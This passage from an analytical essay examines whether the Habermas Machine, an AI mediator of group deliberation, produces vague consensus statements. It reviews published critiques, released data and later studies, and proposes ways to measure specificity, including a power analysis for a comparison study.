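The study contains some evidence against a purely verbal compromise. Participants rated the same fixed position before and after the session, and wording that merely hid their differences should not have changed those ratings. In the virtual citizens' assembly, Tessler and colleagues found that the share who agreed that "we should be trying to reduce the number of people in prison" rose from 60% to 75%. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. These analyses were exploratory, and views on Brexit didn't change. The ratings also concern only the direction of policy, so someone could come to favor having fewer prisoners without having decided, alone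 or with the group, which prisoners should be released.

The science writer Philip Ball raises a similar worry about a different study. His column for The New World, *Critical mass*, covers three *Science* papers on democracy, including one about the HM. Another found wide support for democracy across several countries, but Ball argues that such support means little if people define "democracy" to suit themselves. He doesn't apply this point to the HM's statements. His doubts about the HM concern information technology in general, which he thinks has made political polarisation worse.

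The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik also wrote a commentary on the three papers for *Science*, *Public opinion alone won’t save democracy* (2024). In the passage that Ball quotes, they argue that preventing democratic erosion requires equal attention to institutions, electoral rules and the behaviour of elites. This objection would apply however specific the group statements were.

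Palomo Hernández gives a longer critique of agreement as a goal in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), arguing that the HM's design treats agreement as necessary, so deliberation can't end with people discovering that their positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández also argues that the designers misread Habermas. On this account, Habermas asks people who argue to be open to agreement but doesn't require them to reach it, and in 2022 he called consensus "unattainable".

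The HM has to produce a text even for irreconcilable groups, but nobody has to accept it. This weakens the argument that its statements would be vague because an empty text may be the only one such groups can all sign. When the HM's predecessor wrote statements for divided groups, every member supported the result in only about 41% of rounds, yet the other rounds also ended with a statement. A reader might therefore mistake a statement for an agreement when two of the five members reject it, which is a serious fault but a different one from vagueness.

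Palomo Hernández also objects that the HM presents its final statement as the outcome of a completed process, closed to further debate. This danger would be smaller if the statements really were vague, because a statement like "young people should have some say in politics" settles almost nothing and so leaves most of the debate open.

The paper also calls the HM's idea of fairness utilitarian, saying that the system picks the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. The HM's predecessor used that rule, which gave weak statements an advantage. The HM uses a voting rule instead, and under it weak statements often lack that advantage.

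In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but argues that an AI that generates consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and its implicit rationality. When summarizing the study, Volpe repeats its finding that people considered the AI's statements more informative than the human ones.

These critics have good grounds for saying that the designers optimised the HM for agreement. To conclude that its statements were therefore vague, they would also have to show that people preferred weaker wording and that the system learned to supply it. A weaker claim is easier to accept, but people may still rank a strong claim higher if they believe it.

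Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* describes a related effect in Polis, an online platform that highlights opinions with support across different groups while more divisive views "fade into the background". This changes which opinions get attention, but an opinion that all groups support can still be specific, such as "Fill in the potholes on Station Road by March", which would probably do well on Polis.

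### Private mediation

Palomo Hernández counts four times that a participant acts in a round, twice to write and twice to evaluate. All four happen in private, so nobody has to defend an opinion to anyone else. Sætra likewise says that people in isolated pods are not deliberating, because they miss the disagreement and emotional reactions that help people understand each other's values.

Neither critic connects private mediation to specificity, but it removes one check on vagueness because members can't ask one another what a word like "mature" means.

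Not meeting may also have the opposite effect. In their 2026 essay on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues argue that people who don't meet are freer to express their true feelings. Someone who thinks most teenagers are idiots can write this in a private opinion and list the exact tests teenagers should have to pass. In a room with parents of teenagers, the same person might only mention "some concerns about maturity". Face-to-face groups therefore also have reasons to be vague, and the study didn't compare the HM's statements with texts by groups that had talked.

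At a public event in Boston in February 2025, José Luis Martí of Pompeu Fabra University asked two of the designers whether the HM helps people reach agreement by reasoning or just collects and polishes the common ground they already have. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that Tessler conceded that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and suggested hybrid systems that keep parts of ordinary discussion. If the HM only collects and polishes existing common ground, its statements could be no more specific than the overlap between the members' opinions. But according to the LessWrong explainer, the winning statement in the session on compulsory voting contained a proposal that no member had made.

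In the 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues also answer the complaint about human contact, citing Sætra. They concede that digital deliberation may struggle to build trust and empathy, but call it an open empirical question whether a good proposal needs these, or whether people need them to accept and carry out the proposal later. They also point to post-session surveys, in which participants frequently said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure. This partly answers Sætra's question about understanding, but it doesn't show that the members understood the group statement in the same way.

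### Trust in a neutral machine

A high endorsement rating might be weak evidence about a statement's content if people trusted its source. In a letter to *Science*, *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) argue that participants may have trusted the Habermas Machine because they misunderstood design choices such as its ranking method and tuning. They call for research on how an AI mediator's perceived objectivity affects what groups decide.

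Sætra has a similar concern, that people who believe a statement is neutral may engage less critically with its substance. Such a reader might accept a vague phrase. But he also suggests that people may be less willing to endorse an offer from a machine than the same offer from a person, a possibility Tessler and colleagues discuss as "algorithmic aversion". So the direction of the effect is unclear, and neither letter nor blog post includes data from the experiments.

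The effect would matter most in the comparison with human mediators, if members could tell which statement came from the AI. It can't easily explain why groups preferred statements that used their critiques, because the Habermas Machine wrote both statements in that comparison. It also wouldn't favour vague statements in particular, since a person who trusts the machine may endorse a precise demand as readily as a platitude.

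### What the authors say the statements are for

Tessler and colleagues begin their general defence in the 2024 article by asking whether agreement is a desirable aim. They first answer that a group statement can reflect a wide range of its members' opinions. Such a statement could be very specific, as "three of us want 18 and two want 16" is. But this answer is about what the HM can write, and the designers themselves later classed the statements it wrote in the study as declarations of shared values.

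Their second answer is that people may endorse a statement as a "settled disagreement" because the process was fair. This makes agreement look less coercive, but it also makes endorsement weaker evidence that the statement is specific. A member who endorses a statement because the process was fair might give the same rating to a detailed record of the dispute as to a general paragraph about how much everyone values young people.

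The third answer is that the statements are material for later decisions. Tessler and colleagues develop this most fully in the 2026 essay, where they write that the system should not produce binding policy on its own and that people remain free to criticise, refine or reject its proposals. This contradicts Palomo Hernández's claim that the HM's output is treated as final. Both descriptions have some basis, since the designers intend further discussion but the experimental procedure stopped after one round of critiques.

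The essay also suggests that a statement of the form "we agree on X but disagree on Y" could set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. Such an agenda has to be quite precise, because the people at the next meeting need to know what Y is.

The designers evidently don't regard a lack of detail as a failure in every setting. For negotiations between political parties or countries, the essay suggests that AI might handle the first phase and leave the details of higher-stakes agreements to existing practice. Statements used this way wouldn't need to contain a finished policy. The essay also lists "proposing concrete action plans" among the things such a system could do beyond finding common ground.

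This lowers the standard a statement has to meet but doesn't remove it. If a group agrees that "We should reduce the number of people in prison", its next meeting needn't discuss building more cells for more prisoners, although it will have to work out from scratch whom to release. Agreeing that "Prison policy deserves careful thought" doesn't save the next meeting any work.

The essay's ideas for improving the system might also make the statements more specific. One is to let the AI ask a member a clarifying question, such as "Do you mean every election, or only council elections?", when the reward model's prediction of that person's preference is uncertain. The designers propose this to improve accuracy and fairness, but it would also bring out details that a 65-word opinion leaves out.

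### Whose questions and whose stakes

Palomo Hernández objects that the designers and a language model controlled the agenda. The researchers wrote 175 seed questions, the model generated thousands more from them, and the researchers removed those that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. The seed questions ranged from "Are horoscopes good for people to read?" to whether it would be a good idea to "further increase taxes for corporations", where "further" suggests that taxes have already gone up a lot.

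This objection bears on specificity more than its author suggests, because how much a statement rules out when it takes a side depends heavily on the question. A group that answers yes to "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" has named a policy, since the question contains the number. A group that answers yes on corporation tax has chosen a direction but no rate, and one that answers yes on horoscopes hasn't endorsed any policy. Any average over thousands of questions would mix these cases. As Palomo Hernández notes, the questions aren't strictly part of the HM, so an organiser could supply more exact ones.

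Spang and Coeckelbergh commented on people's unequal stakes in a question in an e-letter, a form of commentary that *Science* screens but doesn't edit, as the Prague research centre CETEP explains. The voting age is a simple example of such a question. The study recruited only adults, so no 16-year-old helped write any statement about votes at 16.

Stakes can also differ within a group, which is where they could affect a statement's detail. For example, one member of a five-person group discussing free childcare might work night shifts and be the only one who cares whether nurseries open at night. The HM gives each member's ranking equal weight, however much the outcome matters to them, so her stronger interest wouldn't help keep that detail in the statement. It would survive if the other four didn't mind it. This example doesn't show how often the HM dropped such details.

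Tessler and colleagues address unequal representation mainly by proposing to include more people. They note that a decision can affect far more people than took part in the deliberation, and that digital tools could let many of them join. *AI and Democratic Publics* mentions the study when discussing hopes that AI could help small citizens' bodies represent the public better, but calls the notion behind such bodies "attractive but implausible". It compares them to a photograph that keeps the public's main features but blurs some of the details. Including everyone would avoid that loss of detail, but Tessler and colleagues worry that it could make the group statement vaguer.

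### Why larger groups might get blander statements

In the 2024 article, Tessler and colleagues wrote that their methods could in theory scale to hundreds of people, and that newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once. They were more cautious in the essay, which they first presented in April 2025 and posted online in January 2026. They wrote there that optimising for endorsement in large groups might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They added that the HM wrote informative statements in small groups, but might not do so in much larger and more diverse ones. Their evidence for the small groups is presumably the outside readers' ratings comparing the HM with amateur mediators.

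The essay doesn't explain in detail why size would have this effect. The simplest of several plausible reasons is that a statement has less room for each opinion when there are more of them. The HM's statements were more than a third as long as five average opinions combined. A thousand such opinions would total 65,000 words, and a statement as long as the HM's would be about 0.2% of that.

A second reason is that small groups often have a majority by chance. Suppose the public splits equally among three detailed policies, and everyone's second choice is the same vague statement. Under the HM's voting rule, a detailed policy is sure to win only if more than half the group puts it first. In a random group of five, one of the three policies has such a majority about 63% of the time. In a random group of 101, the chance is below one in a thousand, so the vague statement nearly always wins.

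Larger groups don't always produce vaguer statements, though. If 60% of the public wants a particular policy, it will have a majority in about 68% of groups of five and 98% of groups of 101. A large group resembles the public more closely than a small one, so its statement should be specific where the public mostly agrees on specifics and bland where it doesn't. An organiser who demanded unanimity would get blander statements in either case. If each person independently has a 90% chance of accepting a provision, everyone in a group of five will accept it 59% of the time, and everyone in a group of 100 about 0.003% of the time.

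A third reason concerns checking, which Tessler and colleagues discuss in detail. They describe mass deliberation as a problem of "scalable oversight", a term from AI safety for supervising systems whose work people can no longer easily check. Hardly anyone can read a thousand opinions to find out whether a statement misreports them or relies on opinions that nobody expressed. People who can't check a text's accuracy have to judge it by how it sounds, and may reward the wrong things. This gives bland statements an advantage, because they make few claims that could turn out to be wrong.

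### Merging statements in stages

Tessler and colleagues propose splitting up large deliberations to make them easier to check. In their example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The HM writes a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for all ten clusters. That makes 111 statements, each with only ten inputs. They based the idea on an earlier experiment in which a version of GPT-3 summarised whole books, although it could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. They think the method would be more transparent, because people could inspect the statements at every level, and that it might also give better results. They haven't tested it, and tables of ten would be twice the size of the groups in the study.

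Whether it would preserve detail depends on how the HM merges two statements. The most cautious way is to rule out only the policies that both statements rule out. The invented statements below use the same four voting-age policies as before (18 in every election, 16 for council elections only, 16 in every election, and 21 in every election).

| Stage | Statement | Policies it rules out |
|---|---|---|
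| First table | "The voting age should be 16 in every election." | The other three |
| Second table | "The voting age should be 16 for council elections and 18 for all others." | The other three |
| The two tables merged | "The voting age should be 16, at least for council elections." | 18 in every election and 21 in every election |
| Merged again, with a cluster that wants 18 in every election | "The voting age should be no higher than 18 in any election." | 21 in every election |

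Each merger is reasonable, and each one loses a policy that the earlier statements had ruled out. But merging in stages is not to blame. If $E(S)$ is the set of policies that statement $S$ excludes, the merged statement excludes only what all its inputs exclude, and the grouping makes no difference:

$$\big(E(A)\cap E(B)\big)\cap E(C)=E(A)\cap E(B)\cap E(C)$$

The Habermas Machine would have reached the same weak statement if it had merged all three at once. Under this rule, merging in stages makes a large deliberation easier to follow but can't make its final statement more specific.

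The HM doesn't follow this rule strictly, since it chooses by predicted rankings and can favour a majority. Suppose instead that a provision moves up a level whenever at least six of the ten inputs contain it. Depending on who sits where, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 supporters out of 1,000 people can carry it into the final statement, and 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 opponents can keep it out against the wishes of the other 875. Random seating makes such extremes very unlikely, but it doesn't protect a provision that 300 of the 1,000 people want. Only about five of the 100 tables would have at least six supporters, so the provision would almost certainly disappear at the next stage.

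An organiser could still find the provision in those five tables' statements, which is an advantage over a single statement from a thousand opinions. The final text could also keep more detail if the HM passed counts up instead of compromises. Adding up counts such as "Sixty-two tables want 16 and 38 want 18" across clusters would lose only the minorities at each table. The HM would need different instructions for this, since its designers trained it to write statements that a group would endorse as its own view.

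The reward model would also face a new task at the second stage. It would presumably have to predict a whole table's preferences from the table's statement, instead of one person's preferences from that person's opinion. If that statement doesn't mention council elections, the model would have no information about whether the ten people behind it all agreed about them, were evenly split or never thought of them.

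## How could the published statements be tested for specificity?

The researchers have published a large collection of the HM's statements, so anyone can test how much they ruled out without rerunning the experiments. The later studies described below either reuse these data or measure similar qualities in newer systems, but none compares the HM's statements with human ones for specificity.

### What the researchers released

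Tessler and colleagues shared their questions, along with human feedback data from the HM's training and evaluation, on the code-sharing site GitHub and in the research archive Zenodo. *Habermas Machine Dataset*, a short third-party guide, lists four files. The descriptions below combine the guide with an account by Dong and colleagues, who used two of the files.

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Candidate comparisons | The candidate statements each participant saw, with that participant's agreement rating, quality rating and ranking |
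| Final preference rankings | Participants' preferences at the end of the process |
| Position statement ratings | Agreement with a fixed answer to the question, before and after deliberation |
| Round survey responses | Answers to the survey at the end of each round |

The candidate comparisons matter most here, because they link the text of each statement to how strongly people endorsed it.

The file needs some cleaning. Dong and colleagues found only a placeholder in the field for each round's top candidate, so they took the statement with the best average rank as the winner. The experiments used the Schulze method, which can pick a different winner. Suppose three members rank a firm statement first out of four and a mild one second, while two members rank the mild statement first and the firm one last. The firm statement wins under the Schulze method because three of the five members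 prefer it to every rival, but the mild one has the better average rank (1.6 against 2.2). Some of the 612 "winners" in the reanalysis may therefore be milder than the statements that actually won. Dong and colleagues also had to remove stray text from 29 statements, because it would have distorted any count of words or commitments.

Neither account mentions the human mediators' statements or the third-party ratings, though the article's description of the release is broad enough to cover both. The mediators' statements could be among the candidate comparisons, because group members ranked and rated them just as they did the HM's. The third-party ratings came from people outside the groups, and none of the four file names suggests that they are included. Anyone planning to compare AI and human statements should first check whether the release contains both.

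Another test could use the candidate comparisons and wouldn't need the mediators. Dong and colleagues scored only winning statements, but the file also includes the losing ones. In the virtual citizens' assembly, each group saw four candidates before the critiques and four after, so the 309 rounds that completed both phases should contain nearly 2,500 statements. A researcher could check whether the more specific candidates tended to beat the less specific ones within a group. This would hold the question and the members constant, which a comparison across groups can't do. It might still miss a real effect, because every candidate from the full HM had already won a simulated election, so the vaguest and most specific drafts may never have reached the members.

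### What later studies measured

Dong and colleagues' ambiguity score is the closest thing to a published measure of specificity for the HM's own statements. Its raters judge statements against concrete cases. A rater's verdict on a case counts as 1 for "permits and doesn't prohibit", 0 for the reverse, and 0.5 for "neither". If $\bar{x}$ is the average verdict across raters, the disagreement about that case is

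$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

The value of $d$ is 0 when everyone gives the same clear verdict and 1 when the average verdict is one half. The ambiguity score is the average of $d$ over all cases.

The formula can give the highest possible ambiguity score to a statement that takes no position, even when raters agree perfectly about what it means. For example, raters could judge whether the invented sentence from earlier, "Parliament should settle the voting age after hearing from young people", permits a voting age of 16. If every rater says that it neither permits nor prohibits this, the average verdict is 0.5 and the sentence gets the highest score. If the raters instead assume that a statement permits whatever it doesn't prohibit, the sentence scores 0. A high score can therefore come from vagueness or from a lack of specificity. Dong and colleagues include both on purpose, and they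 show that the score splits exactly into a part for individual raters' indecision and a part for differences between raters.

The answers about prohibition would be a more useful measure of specificity on their own, because the share of cases that most raters say a statement prohibits directly estimates how much it rules out. Dong and colleagues have published their data, so if the files keep the two answers separate, someone could compute this share for all 612 statements without collecting any more. The estimates would still depend on raters simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small Google model, typically 30 at a time, and on cases invented by GPT-5.

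The same paper also scored statements written by people in four public discussions on Polis, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Polis sorts participants into two opinion groups by how they vote. Dong and colleagues measured a statement's appeal to both sides by the lower of the two groups' agreement rates. If vague wording made people more likely to agree, the more ambiguous statements should have scored higher on this measure. None of the four discussions showed a stable relationship in that direction, and in the one about energy the correlation was negative (between −0.14 and −0.30) over a range of cut-offs. The HM wrote none of these statements, so the results are evidence about how people react to ambiguous proposals in general.

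In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a newer online platform of the same name that borrows the HM's voting rule. An AI agent interviews each user, then writes and ranks statements on the user's behalf. They compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement from the same opinions, in ten deliberations. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the statements on two qualities.

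Actionability ran from 1, for a pure principle, to 5, for something that reads like legislation. Representativeness was the share of comparisons in which the judge thought a statement suited an agent's user better than one from a single plain prompt, so the plain prompt scores 50% by definition. Three of the ten methods show the main result:

| Method | Representativeness (GPT judge) | Representativeness (Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge) | Actionability (Claude judge) |
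|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own process | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One plain prompt | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One prompt that asks for specifics | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The platform's winning statements scored around 2, which the scale defines as a direction without specifics, even though its agents have instructions to rank vague statements low. The HM's participants never had such instructions. The HM's voting rule should favour much the same kind of statement, one that takes a clear side but leaves the details open.

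Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off, because a statement that names an actor or a deadline takes a position that some people won't endorse. The steepness of the trade-off depends on which of their two judges is used. The specific statements suited users only 26% of the time according to the GPT judge, but 87% according to the Claude judge, a rate not far below that of the platform's own process. Across all ten methods, the correlation between the two qualities is about zero for the GPT judge and about 0.4 for the Claude judge, because several methods did badly on both. No human rated any of these statements, so the study gives a reason to look for a trade-off in the HM's data but can't show that there is one.

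Two other studies provide little evidence about specificity. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) ran an HM-style procedure on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and varied the number of drafts from 1 to 50. Its measure, egalitarian perplexity, is based on how predictable a text is to a language model. The procedure scored 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with 50 (lower is better), with no clear trend in between. Platitudes are usually predictable, so a good score might even be a sign of generic text. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reuses opinions by 1,034 participants in a 2023 UK experiment, apparently the HM study, but leaves out the group statements.

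### Counting commitments and counting excluded policies

One way to measure specificity is to count the commitments in a statement that someone could later check. Another is to list concrete policies and see which ones the statement rules out. The two tests can give opposite results, as a pair of short texts on prisons shows.

- **Real:** the opening of the virtual citizens' assembly's statement on prisons, quoted in part earlier. It supports "trying to reduce the number of people in prison" and calls for "increasing emphasis" on community-based punishment and rehabilitation.
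- **Invented:** "The Ministry of Justice should publish the number of prisoners every month, report on it to Parliament every year and let a committee of MPs question the minister about it every spring."

Counting commitments requires a rule for what qualifies. A strict rule might require an action and either a date or an amount. Under that rule, the real opening contains no commitments, because a government can try to reduce the number of prisoners without any prisoners leaving, and the statement gives no measure for "increasing emphasis". The invented statement contains three. On Low and colleagues' scale, the real opening would probably get a 2 and the invented statement a 4. A looser rule that also accepted any change a reader could look up in official statistics would give the real opening one or perhaps two commitments.

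The table applies the other test, with five invented policies.

| Policy | Real opening | Invented statement |
|---|---|---|
| Send 10,000 more people to prison | Rules it out | Allows it |
| Keep the number of prisoners as it is | Rules it out | Allows it |
| Replace prison sentences under six months with community service | Allows it | Allows it |
| Release half of all prisoners this year | Allows it | Allows it |
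| Cut the number by a tenth, but publish the figures only every five years | Allows it | Rules it out |

The real opening rules out two policies and the invented statement rules out one, although the invented statement contains three commitments and the real opening contains none. All three commitments concern paperwork, so a minister who wanted to double the prison population could sign the invented statement.

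Counting commitments identifies promises that someone could hold the group to, which helps an organiser who has to follow up. But the method gives a trivial promise the same weight as a major one. It also tends to score longer texts higher, and the total depends on how a coder divides up a sentence (the invented statement could be counted as a single commitment to transparency). Having two coders apply the rule separately can at least show whether it gives consistent results.

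Counting excluded policies comes closest to the definition of specificity, but the result depends on which policies are listed. With four more policies about publishing statistics, the invented statement would score higher on this test too. A fair way to write the list is to draw it from the members' opinions before anyone has read the group statements, so that it covers what the group cared about. Readers should also be able to answer "unclear", since they might disagree about whether a call for community-based punishment rules out simply releasing half of all prisoners. Counting the "unclear" answers separately would measure vagueness apart from specificity.

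### Matching a statement to its group

A generic statement could have come from almost any group that discussed the question. One test is to show readers a group statement together with the opinions of four groups and ask which group the statement belongs to. Readers who guess will be right 25% of the time. If they are right 70% of the time, the statement must contain something particular to its group.

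The virtual citizens' assembly suits this test well because every group discussed the same questions. The reanalysis has about 38 rounds for each of its eight questions. The four groups should have the same balance of opinion, such as three for and two against. Otherwise, readers could identify the right group just from the side the statement takes.

A statement could pass this test without committing anyone to anything. "One of us has a brother in prison and worries about him" would be easy to match to its group but rules out no policy. A statement that copied a member's phrases would also be easier to match, and the HM's predecessor once copied most of an opinion word for word. A specific statement could also fail. If all four groups wanted to replace sentences under six months with community service, all four might get the same specific statement, and readers could only guess which group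 it came from.

A computer can do a rough version of this test by measuring how similar the statements on one question are to each other. Low and colleagues did this for the opinions that agents wrote on their users' behalf. When agents wrote without a fresh interview, the average similarity between two opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 out of a possible 1. After an interview on the topic it was 0.649, based on only 33 opinions. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. The same calculation would be an easy way to find stock phrases in the HM's statements, but the statements might also be similar because the groups agreed.

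### Automatic specificity scores

Thousands of statements are too many for people to read closely, so software that scores each sentence would be convenient. Some programs learn from examples that people have labelled general or specific. Others look words up in a list of about 40,000 English words and phrases that people have rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). One can also ask a language model for a score.

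These scores mostly measure how specific a text sounds. Dong and colleagues compared some of them with human judgements of 20 university policies on speech, which ranged from a precise ban on true threats to "The university affirms its commitment to truth." Thirty American adults, balanced by party, applied each policy to 20 real controversies. Scores from the concreteness dictionary had little relation to how much these people disagreed about a policy. A language model's direct ratings of ambiguity were somewhat more closely related to disagreement, but the relationship was still weak.

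The researchers then wrote 20 policies designed to make such scores fail. Half sounded vague but had an agreed meaning, and half sounded concrete but depended on a disputed term. An invented example of the second kind is "Every competent resident over 16 may vote from 1 May 2027", which looks precise but doesn't define "competent". Language models that rated the policies directly ranked them in nearly the reverse order of the researchers' own ambiguity score. This is a reason for caution about such scores, but it doesn't measure how often they fail on ordinary text, because the researchers built the set to expose this weakness and simulated the raters behind their own score.

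The ratings also depend on the instructions. When Low and colleagues first asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate actionability, it gave 95% of the statements a 2. They had to define each level and give an example of each before the scores spread out. They also found that win rates for representativeness varied a good deal with the model that wrote the statements. A comparison of AI text with human text would be especially prone to this problem, since a language model may respond to the style of one of the two.

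Automatic specificity scores could still help with the HM's data if researchers first checked them against a few hundred statements scored by hand. Researchers could then use the scores to find the most and least specific statements for closer reading.

### A study that would settle the comparison

The question of whether the HM's statements were more specific than the human mediators' needs people to read both. A study could work like this:

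1. For each group and question, take the HM's statement and the mediator's. If the release doesn't include the mediators' statements, the researchers would have to supply them, or someone would have to run new groups.
2. Have someone who hasn't seen either statement write a list of ten policies based on the members' opinions.
3. Show readers the two statements in random order, without saying who or what wrote them. For each policy, readers record whether each statement rules it out, allows it or leaves it unclear. They then choose the more specific statement of the two.
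4. Compare the results with the endorsement ratings that the group's own members gave.

Readers may guess from its style which statement the AI wrote. The researchers should ask them to guess at the end and check whether those who guessed correctly gave different answers from the rest.

The HM's statements were longer on average, so the study also has to control for length. The simplest approach is to keep only pairs of nearly equal length, but this could discard a large share of them. Keeping half would leave at most 150 of the original pairs. A new experiment could give the HM and the mediators the same word limit. Trimming the existing statements would be a mistake, because whoever trimmed them would decide which commitments to cut.

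The endorsement ratings make it possible to estimate whether specificity cost a statement support. For each pair, let $E$ be the HM's average endorsement minus the mediator's, $D$ the number of policies the HM's statement rules out minus the number the mediator's does, and $L$ the difference in words. One can then fit

$$E = a + b\,D + c\,L$$

Here $a$ is the HM's lead when the two statements are equally specific and equally long. A negative $b$ means that the more specific statement in a pair tends to get less support. If $b$ were −0.2 and the HM's statements ruled out one fewer policy than the mediators' on average, vagueness would account for 0.2 points of the HM's lead on the seven-point scale. If $b$ is close to zero, vagueness didn't help the HM, even if its statements are less specific.

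This would still be a correlation, because specific statements may differ from general ones in other ways, such as how well argued they are. To find out whether specificity itself changes endorsement, researchers could take one statement, add or remove a single commitment, and randomly assign new participants to one of the two versions.

### How many pairs it would need

The human mediator experiment had 75 groups and four rounds, so it can supply at most 300 pairs. Whether this is enough depends on the size of the difference. Suppose that readers find the HM's statement more specific in 60% of pairs and the mediator's in 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent pairs needed is

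$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\times\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2\approx 194$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Pairs from the same group are not independent, because one person wrote all four human statements for that group. That mediator's taste for detail or for platitudes will probably push several of the results in the same direction. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same group, 300 pairs give only about as much information as $300/(1+3\rho)$ independent ones.

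| Correlation within a group | Equivalent number of independent pairs | Chance of detecting a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 231 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 188 | 79% |
| 0.3 | 158 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 59% |

The original pairs would be enough if the correlation is below about 0.18 and nearly all the pairs are usable. Matching for length could easily exclude too many of them.

Readers' mistakes also make a difference harder to detect. Suppose the HM's statement is more specific in 60% of pairs, and each reader identifies the more specific statement 70% of the time. If five readers made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 84% of the time. The majority would then pick the HM's statement in only about 57% of pairs, and the study would need about 430 independent pairs instead of 194.

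The study would also need more groups if the true difference in specificity were smaller. Group members preferred the HM's statements by only 56% to 44%. If the HM's statements were more specific in only 56% of pairs, the study would need about 543 independent pairs, even if readers never misjudged which statement was more specific. With four rounds per group and a correlation of 0.1 between rounds in the same group, it would need about 177 groups, more than twice as many as the original experiment had.
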